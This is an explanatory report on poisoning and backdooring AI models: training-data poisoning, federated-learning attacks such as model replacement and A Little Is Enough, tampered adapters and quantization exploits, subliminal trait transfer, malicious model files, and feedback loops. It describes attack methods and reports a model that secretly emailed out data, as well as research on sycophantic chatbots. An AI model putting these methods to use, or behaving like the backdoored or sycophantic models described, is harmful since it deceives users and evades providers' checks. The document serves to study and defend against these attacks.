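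Even so, the result undermines an obvious safety check. A provider that is unsure about a batch of data might fine-tune a test model on it, see nothing wrong and add it to the rest. Under the conditions Clarke and colleagues describe, the rest of the data then activates the poison. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) likewise showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

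### How the poison could get in

An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents still has to get them into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this without inside access.

One attack relied on expired web addresses. Large image collections were often lists of addresses and captions, from which each user downloaded the pictures separately. If the owner of an address let it lapse, anyone could buy it and serve a different picture to later users. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known collections. It then simulated an attack by swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of one collection, in its own copy. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time.

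The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before a periodic snapshot of the site. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on the snapshots, and an edit captured in one stays in that copy for good. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all the collections they studied, and six of the ten collections now support checks that a downloaded file is the original one. These particular attacks have therefore become harder, although some image collections released afterwards still lacked such checks.

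Public comment sections are a more recent candidate. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen web page would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

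or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

This probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the volume of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need thousands of surviving comments and millions of attempts. Nobody seems to have tested which of the two matters. The team also posted no comments on real sites, some of which would have blocked them, and used only one developer's filters.

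An attacker can also poison a model by rating answers dishonestly, since developers often train models on which answers people prefer. This seems to take more poisoned data than planting documents does. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a general-purpose backdoor. That experiment did not vary the amount of clean data, however, so it can't show whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the ratings or a fixed number of them.

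Some systems also learn from documents that outsiders submit. Suppose the applicant-ranking company retrains on 10,000 applications each quarter. Fifty doctored CVs would be 0.5% of the data, and a dishonest recruitment agency could easily send that many. But the agency controls only the text of the CVs. The labels come from the recruiters' choices, so the agency would have to put its chosen phrase into CVs that recruiters were likely to pick anyway. The attack would be much easier for someone who could edit the hiring records, because they could change the labels directly.

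The thousands of ordinary applications in the same batch might not dilute the attack much, because they have the same format but lack the phrase, and that kind of contrast strengthened the poison in *Homeopathic Learning*. But none of these studies involved training a system to rank job applicants, so the figure of 50 is only a rough guide.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

So far, all of these results come from researchers who poisoned their own models. There is much less public evidence of real attempts. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for signs that someone had bought lapsed web addresses to plant images, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would have no visible effect until someone used the trigger.

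The clearest public case of poisoning affecting a deployed system is still Tay, Microsoft's short-lived Twitter chatbot. Users fed it racist and abusive material, and it began to post similar material. But the cause is somewhat unclear, because some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat after them, which requires no learning.

The Pravda network's effect is harder to judge. This large group of websites republishes pro-Russian claims in many languages, and it publishes so much for so few human readers that some analysts think it is aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate test in which only about 5% of answers contained such claims.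 About 8% of answers referred to the network's sites, mostly on topics that better sources had hardly covered.

The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim it has just found, even if the claim never affected its weights. There is decent evidence that the network has influenced some chatbot answers, but no public proof that it has changed a deployed model.

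Nightshade is a tool for artists that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024. It makes small changes to an image so that an image generator trained on it learns, for instance, to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt a single concept in a well-known generator. Many artists have downloaded the tool, but nobody appears to have shown publicly that it has damaged a generator in commercial use.

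Poison Fountain is the most openly hostile of these campaigns. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported its launch in January 2026. The campaign asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, where programs that collect training data will find them. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The campaign's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

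The launch report contained no evidence of an effect on any model, and it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily developers could remove the material. The campaign's goal of making models worse in general may also be difficult to achieve, because attacks of that kind have usually needed a large share of the training data. The low counts in the backdoor experiments apply to attacks meant to produce one narrow behaviour without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

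## How can a model be poisoned through its components?

A provider can check every example it trains on and still release a poisoned model, because other people may have produced part of it. The applicant-ranking company, for instance, downloads only the weights of its language model and never sees the data used to train them.

People use "model poisoning" in at least three ways. The AI Act uses it for attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". That wording covers the downloaded language model because the company then fine-tunes it. Read literally, the wording leaves out a finished model that a provider puts into a product without further training.

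In research on federated learning, model poisoning means tampering directly with the updates that participants send. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with data poisoning, in which a participant computes its update from fabricated data. Its definition of model poisoning does not cover tampering with downloaded models.

The broadest usage of "model poisoning" covers any tampering with a trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) comes close, using the term for hidden behaviour in a model's weights and treating malicious code separately. Some attacks fit only the broad definition. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on attacks against the hardware underlying major AI models. If such an attack happens while a finished model is running,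 it involves neither a training component nor an update. But the broad definition arguably leaves out federated updates, which arrive before training has finished, and it overlaps with data poisoning. If bad training data gives a model a backdoor, its developer has a data poisoning problem and the developer's customers have a model poisoning problem. Some writers ignore the distinction, and InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* is about data poisoning.

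A provider should ask what a supplier means by "protection against model poisoning", because the supplier might offer a filter for federated updates when the provider needs a check on downloaded weights.

### Why one participant can take over an average

Federated learning suits organisations that can't or won't pool their data. Shejwalkar and colleagues list Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses it to predict the next word, and the Chinese bank WeBank, which uses it to predict credit risk. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each one trains the model a little further on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in every parameter. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server adds the mean of the updates to the shared model:

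$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_k$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $\nabla_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $n$ is the number of participants in the round, and $\eta$ is a step size that the server chooses.

Suppose ten employers train a shared applicant-ranking model this way, with $\eta=1$, and one of its parameters is 1.0. Nine employers find no reason to change it and send an update of 0, while the tenth sends 20. The mean update is $(9\times 0+20)/10=2$, so the parameter moves to 3.0.

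Averaging puts no limit on the size of an update, so an attacker can get the change it wants by multiplying that change by the number of participants. A thousand honest participants would offer no more protection than nine, because the attacker could multiply by a larger number. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of federated poisoning, describes an attack called model replacement that does this to every parameter at once. It replaces the shared model with the attacker's own version, which contains a backdoor. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates are small and mostly cancel out.

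If the server took the median of the ten updates instead of the mean, it would get 0, and the parameter would stay at 1.0.

### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

The median is one of several robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of unusual updates. The server can't inspect anyone's data, so these rules compare the updates with one another.

A trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the rest, where $m$ is the assumed number of attackers. Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. In the example, with $m=1$, an honest update has seven identical neighbours and scores 0, while the attacker's update scores $7\times 20^2=2{,}800$. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages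 several updates. Norm bounding keeps every update but shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size.

The table applies each rule to the ten employers. It also gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for an image classifier with 1,000 participants who held different kinds of data.

| Rule | Where the parameter ends up | Image classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 86.6% |
| Median | 1.0 | 84.2% |
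| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.0 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 86.2% |
| Norm bounding, with a limit of 1 | 1.1 | 86.6% |

Krum's poor accuracy probably comes from keeping only one participant's update each round and discarding the rest. This matters most when participants hold different data.

A milder version of the same problem affects the other filtering rules. Suppose the tenth employer hires welders and the other nine hire office staff. The welding employer's legitimate updates may look like an attack, and a server that filters them out will train a model that ranks welders badly. A provider could easily introduce bias this way while solving a security problem.

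### Attacks that hide among honest updates

The example was easy to defend against because all the honest updates were identical. Suppose instead that the nine honest employers send values spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.4, with a median of 0. If the attacker adds a 20, the median of all ten becomes 0.05. It also becomes 0.05 if the attacker sends 0.1, a value that looks ordinary.

In an attack called A Little Is Enough, several dishonest participants estimate how much honest updates vary, then all send values slightly to one side of the average. The shift in each round is small, but all the shifts are in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a way to evade Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, a rule that combines the first two.

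Inner product manipulation exploits the fact that many robust aggregation rules guarantee a result within some distance of the honest mean, but not one that points in the same direction. If the honest mean is 0.1 and the guaranteed distance is 0.3, a result of −0.2 satisfies the guarantee and moves the model the wrong way. The Fang attack tailors the bad update to the server's rule. Against Krum, for example, it searches for an update that Krum will select as the most typical.

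The Neurotoxin attack plants a backdoor mainly in the parameters that honest participants rarely update, so their later training is less likely to overwrite it. In a distributed backdoor attack, each dishonest participant plants only a fragment of the trigger.

Robust aggregation is still useful despite these attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median, Krum and similar rules still work well against crude attacks, such as random noise or updates with their signs flipped. The team built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences because earlier papers had typically tested each defence in isolation, against a limited set of attacks. A defence's published success rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks its designers chose to test.

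### How many dishonest participants are realistic?

Many published attacks also assumed a very powerful attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that leading attacks let the adversary control up to 25% of participants, which would be 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations.

The team reran existing attacks, along with stronger ones of its own, with a smaller share of devices compromised. It assumed that an attacker might poison the data on 0.1% of devices, or take over the training software on 0.01%, which is harder. Even with plain averaging, poisoned data lowered accuracy on a handwriting task only from 83.4% to 81.4%. Against simple robust rules, attackers who controlled 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding, which takes almost no computation, protected the model about as well as much more complex rules.

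Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is "highly robust in practice". This is a useful correction, but it slightly overstates the robustness of plain averaging. Direct manipulation of updates on 0.01% of devices cut accuracy on the handwriting task by ten points, to 73.4%. Among a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000, and criminals have taken over more devices than that before.

The study also tested only attacks that lower accuracy for everyone, so it can't reassure a provider that is worried about a backdoor.

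It is also less informative about small groups. In cross-silo learning, up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective there. They argue that model poisoning is unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. This is a plausible argument about trust, not an experimental result. One compromised employer out of ten is 10% of the participants, a thousand times the share that lowered accuracy by ten points in the phone setting. A provider in this position should use a robust rule and also check how well its partners secure their systems.

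### Poison from a supplier

Most providers will never run federated training, but many download or buy part of their model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can tamper with an open-weight model and redistribute it.

The tampered part can be small. Many people customise a language model with an adapter, a separate file of adjustments that leaves the original weights alone. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

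$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A provider could verify the base model perfectly and then add a backdoor by loading somebody else's adapter. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used a single adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models. The models had different architectures, and the backdoor made them insert malicious code into particular software projects.

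Encoders, another shared part, turn an image or text into a list of numbers that other models use as input. Jia, Liu and Gong reported in *BadEncoder* (2022) that classifiers for several tasks inherited a backdoor from one tampered image encoder. A classifier can inherit the backdoor even if its builders use only clean data.

A tampered component can also expose the data used to fine-tune it. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that an attacker can alter pre-trained weights so that fine-tuning stores individual training examples in them, which the attacker can later recover. For the ranking company, these examples would be people's job applications. Training on its own premises would not prevent this, because the backdoor would already be in the weights it downloaded.

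Some tampering has no visible effect until the provider changes the model. Companies often compress a model before using it, by rounding its weights to fewer possible values. If every weight is rounded to the nearest whole number, for example, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed one. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) used this overlap to build models that behaved well at full precision and badly after compression, for example by writing insecure code. Researchers have since built models in which ordinary fine-tuning triggers the hidden behaviour.

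Fine-tuning and compression change a model, so a provider that tests a downloaded model before these steps needs to repeat the tests on the version it sells.

Poisoning may do more damage when the model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security analysis, describes how poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on a developer's machine.

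### Traits that pass through another model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another model, the teacher. If someone has tampered with the teacher, the student can pick up the resulting behavior even when the text looks harmless.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a language model can pass traits to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the team filtered out those with bad associations, such as 666.

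The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's new trait has shifted its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

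$$\Delta_S=\alpha J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\alpha\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it usually moves towards it, whatever the training text is about. If the student started from different weights, its own $J$ would be different and the argument would fail. The calculation covers only one small step, so the experiments are better evidence for what happens over a full training run.

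This case is hard to classify under the definitions. The student model's developer receives only data, and nothing in that data looks wrong, but the fault lies in the model that generated it.

The need for a shared starting point limits attackers, although many companies build on the same few open models. Suppose the ranking company used a tampered copy of its base model to write practice CVs, then trained a clean copy on them. A reviewer could read every CV and find no sign of tampering, so knowing which model wrote them would be more useful than reading them.

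### Malicious code in model files

A downloaded model usually includes code as well as weights. Files in some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can also run commands as soon as someone opens them. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, an account of a one-person demonstration from early 2025, distinguishes this risk from behaviour hidden in the weights.

Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. It can steal passwords or take over a computer without changing the model's answers. Security teams have tools for it, including scanners and file formats that store only numbers. Those tools can't find a backdoor in the weights, because a poisoned weight is just another number. Providers also can't always refuse to run a model's code, since some newer architectures need custom code to work.

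This distinction matters when reading incident reports because most documented cases on model-sharing sites involve malware. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study in which the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models (about 0.04%) on Hugging Face, the largest such site. In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two models there whose deliberately broken pickle files got past the site's scanner.

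### Poisoned weights on model-sharing sites

The best-known case of tampered weights on Hugging Face was a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. The company edited an open model to give one false answer, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it under a misspelling of the original developer's name. The edited model's score on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

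By 2026 this kind of tampering had become cheap. In July, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear described on X how she had planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, which *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) also reported. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that links to her post, gives more detail. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw kept appearing with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

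Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that the German backdoor needed in GPT-3.5-turbo. This may be partly because Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning process and could choose settings that suited the attack, which someone who slips examples into another company's data can't do. Antipov's report gives no success rate, so the result is hard to compare with laboratory studies. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies Paxton-Fear as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code and so has a commercial interest in the subject. None of this makes the demonstration implausible. Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan of the company Origin that secretly emailed out data while it worked on drug development.

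Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also argues that nobody could reliably detect such poisoning, because experts can't yet analyze a model's weights to learn everything the model does, as they can with an ordinary program.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post, objects that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Anyone who sticks to the official release and checks the hash is unaffected. This is right about tampered copies, including Mithril's, and it makes signatures and provenance records worth having. But a matching hash is no help if the poison got in before the official release, through the developer's own training data or a dishonest employee.

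It also doesn't help if the developer planted the behaviour on purpose. Semgrep remarks that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem", since developers openly train their models to refuse some requests, and the same methods could give a model a hidden preference. Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't naturally describe a company training its own model. But the ranking company never authorised its supplier to favour certain applicants, so the phrase probably covers a supplier that secretly trained the model to favour them.

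## How do a system's decisions bias the data it learns from next?

The applicant-ranking system can distort its own training data in three ways. The company never learns how well an applicant would have done unless a recruiter, guided by the ranking, interviews them. Applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the system once they find out what it ranks highly. When a recruiter follows the ranking, the company records that choice as if it were the recruiter's independent opinion.

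These mechanisms are easier to understand separately, but they often operate together. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process they affect and points out that the overall bias depends on which loops are present at the same time.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police. Suppose a town has one patrol and two districts, A and B, with the same true crime rate. The records happen to start with 10 incidents in A and 5 in B. Each day the patrol goes to A with a probability equal to A's share of the recorded incidents. If the officers find a crime, they add it to that district's record. Nobody records anything in the other district that day.

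Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. You draw a ball from an urn with 10 red and 5 black balls, put it back, and add another ball of the same colour. The next recorded incident will be in A with probability 10/15, which would raise A's share to 11/16. Otherwise it will be in B, and A's share will fall to 10/16. A's expected share after that incident is therefore

$$\frac{10}{15}\cdot\frac{11}{16}+\frac{5}{15}\cdot\frac{10}{16}=\frac{160}{240}=\frac{2}{3}$$

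The expected share is still two thirds, the same as at the start. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share remains two thirds after a million incidents, and more data never moves it towards the correct value of one half.

In any single town, A's share of the patrols will settle at a fixed value, which Ensign and colleagues show is a random draw from a Beta(10, 5) distribution, with a mean of two thirds. In about 9% of cases, A would end up with less than half of the patrols, so the loop doesn't always exaggerate the original imbalance. But it always stops the software from learning that the districts are the same, and anyone looking at the records would see a steady figure with plenty of data behind it.

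Now suppose the rates differ slightly, so that a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of recorded incidents, the odds that the next one is in B are

$$\frac{n_B}{n_A}\times\frac{0.11}{0.10}$$

The odds that a new incident comes from B are always 10% higher than the odds in the existing records, so new incidents keep raising B's share of the records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets nearly all the patrols, although allocating them in proportion to crime would give it only 52%.

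B's share of patrols can grow very slowly. If we ignore chance and start with 10 incidents in each district, B would not receive 90% of the patrols until the records contained hundreds of billions of incidents. A larger gap between the districts' rates speeds this up, as does discarding old data. The team simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the district with the higher rate, but that district's share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

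Residents' reports reduce the problem because they come from both districts, wherever the patrol is. If reports and patrol findings count equally, the team's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which is doubtful.

The team's correction is to down-weight incidents from heavily patrolled districts. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should ignore 90% of the incidents they find there, and 10% of those they find in B. Let $x$ be A's share of the patrols and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the true rates. The expected additions to the two records are then

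$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so the new records are in the same ratio as the true rates. In the example with equal rates, both districts gain incidents equally fast and A's share falls towards one half. The correction changes only the data that goes into the software, and in the team's simulations it brought patrols close to the right proportions.

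Correcting the bias by discarding incidents wastes data. If patrols are split 90/10 between two districts with equal crime rates, the police would discard 82% of the incidents they found. They could instead keep every incident and weight it by one divided by the probability that its district was patrolled, a method survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. Either way, a district that is never patrolled contributes no data. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't.

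Recommender systems have a similar problem, since users can't rate what the system never shows them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that this affects testing as well as training. If the developer adds the new ratings to the test set, the test will also be biased towards the items the system already favours. A fixed data set can reveal existing bias, but developers need live use or a simulation to see how a feedback loop amplifies it.

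### Predictions that change what they predict

In the policing example, the software affected what the police recorded but not how much crime there was. Many predictions change the outcome itself. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and analyses what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the resulting data.

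They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears while a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then means choosing the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is a case with its outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

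Take a model that predicts a single number, and suppose the average outcome is 10 plus half the current prediction. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so retraining gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=10+\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_t$$

Starting from 10, the predictions rise to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 with successive retraining, and settle at 20. At that point the average outcome is also 20, so further retraining changes nothing, and a provider that compared predictions with outcomes would find no systematic error. But without feedback the average would have been 10, so the predictions caused half of that 20. A loop like this could easily pass for the consistent performance that Article 15 requires. To measure the average without feedback, the provider would need some cases that the predictions did not influence.

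Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three conditions hold:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction and has one clear minimum.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- The data is not too sensitive to the model. Moving the parameters by some distance shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, and $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$.

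Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is one half, so each round halves the gap to 20. If outcomes rose by 1.5 for each unit of prediction, the predictions would grow without limit. If the average outcome were instead 10 minus the prediction, the predictions would alternate between 0 and 10.

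Real systems often break these conditions. For instance, the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in the network's weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if even one condition fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) handles neural networks by assuming that the data depends on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This assumption is reasonable because people react to predictions and never see the weights.

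Keeping older data can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier versions converges for a broader class of problems. In the example that jumped between 0 and 10, training on the last two rounds together gives 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25 and 5.6, eventually settling at 5.

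Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result for anyone. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest possible error on the data it brings about. But a model can also lower its error by making people more predictable. In one of their examples, a model estimates a biased coin's chances, and its estimate shifts those chances further in the direction of the bias. The model with the lowest error overstates the bias, because doing so makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

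People also deliberately change their behavior in response to a system's decisions. In the team's credit simulation, loan applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, while their chance of repaying stayed the same. The loan records were real, but the team assumed how applicants would react. Job applicants do much the same thing when they copy a phrase that the ranking system scores highly. The phrase then becomes less informative, the next version of the system gives it less weight, and applicants move on to another one.

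Nolte and colleagues class feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a change in the data a model receives after training. Another cause is a hospital buying a new X-ray machine. Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining the model. This works well for the new X-ray machine, but it continues a feedback loop because the system's earlier decisions shaped the new training data.

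### Retraining a medical model on patients it helped

A medical model that works well can bias its own training data. Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive-care patients with a certain warning sign would die without extra treatment. The model flags everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, doctors treat them, and only 20 in 100 die. When the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version predicts a 20% risk and stops flagging such patients. Doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 in 100 die again. The next version flags them again. This loop never settles because a small change in predicted risk around the 30% threshold causes a large change in treatment, which violates the sensitivity condition.

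Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated how a model's influence on treatment affects the data used to retrain it. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems, and varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. For a model that predicted deaths, they kept it set to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one round of retraining, specificity fell by 9% to 39%. More false alarms would probably make doctors less inclined to act on the true ones.

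Models can worsen each other's performance in the same way. A model that predicted death had 8% to 15% lower specificity when trained after a hospital had started using another model, which predicted kidney injury. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A provider's sound model could therefore become less accurate because the hospital adopted another model.

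Predictive models in health care can become "victims of their own success", according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting*. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating such models that worked in every setting, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was used. Their study used real admissions but simulated the treatment and its effects, and it covered only yes-or-no predictions.

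Doctors' trust in a model can also make its decline harder to detect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below it. In a simulation of high-risk patients, it took substantially longer to detect that the model was failing. In another simulation, the doctors' behavior made little difference because the untreated patients happened to be those whose risk had changed most.

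### Agreement is not an independent judgement

Many systems learn from what their users accept. This would be reasonable if users made up their own minds, but they often don't.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants saw five candidates and chose three to interview. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no apparent difference. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes 13% more often.

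This was an online experiment, and working recruiters might be more careful because their own jobs are at stake. Still, the result undermines the idea that a human reviewer will break the loop. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers behind the experiment, argues that rules requiring such review are not enough, because reviewers can't reliably spot the bias they pick up from the AI.

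A system's recommendations can also influence people's later judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged each array before seeing the classifier's answer. They chose "more sad" about 50% of the time at the start and 61% of the time in the last block.

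The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the faces gave it little reliable information about how people would answer, it could improve its score by favouring the more common answer. The team tested this by training the classifier on two artificial sets of labels, each with a 3% bias towards "more sad". Its bias stayed at 3% when the labels were otherwise correct, but when they were random, it classified every array as "more sad". This is a risk in hiring, where experienced people often disagree about the same CV.

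When other people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but 11% of disagreements with a person. In a separate task about moving dots, however, working with an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. People were less aware of a biased algorithm's influence than of an accurate one's, although both were equally strong.

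Glickman and Sharot showed that each step can amplify bias, but they did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so they did not follow a loop through several rounds. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) followed one through 90 rounds, without human participants. The researchers expanded an image classifier's training set from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures, some of them labelled by earlier versions of the classifier. The classifier increasingly overused the label "dog", and this bias grew faster when the classifier supplied more of the labels. Its overall accuracy still rose because it had more data, by 2.4% when it supplied half the new labels and by 1.6% when it supplied four fifths. A provider tracking only accuracy would therefore have missed the growing bias.

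Training chatbots on user approval has the same weakness. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it, but made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

### How much comes from the field?

The evidence for these loops is mostly simulation and laboratory work.

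| Study | Kind of evidence | Part of the loop it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Proof and simulation | Many rounds, with simulated patrols |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Proof, and simulation on real credit records | Many rounds, with assumed human responses |
| Vaid and colleagues | Simulation on real hospital records | One retraining |
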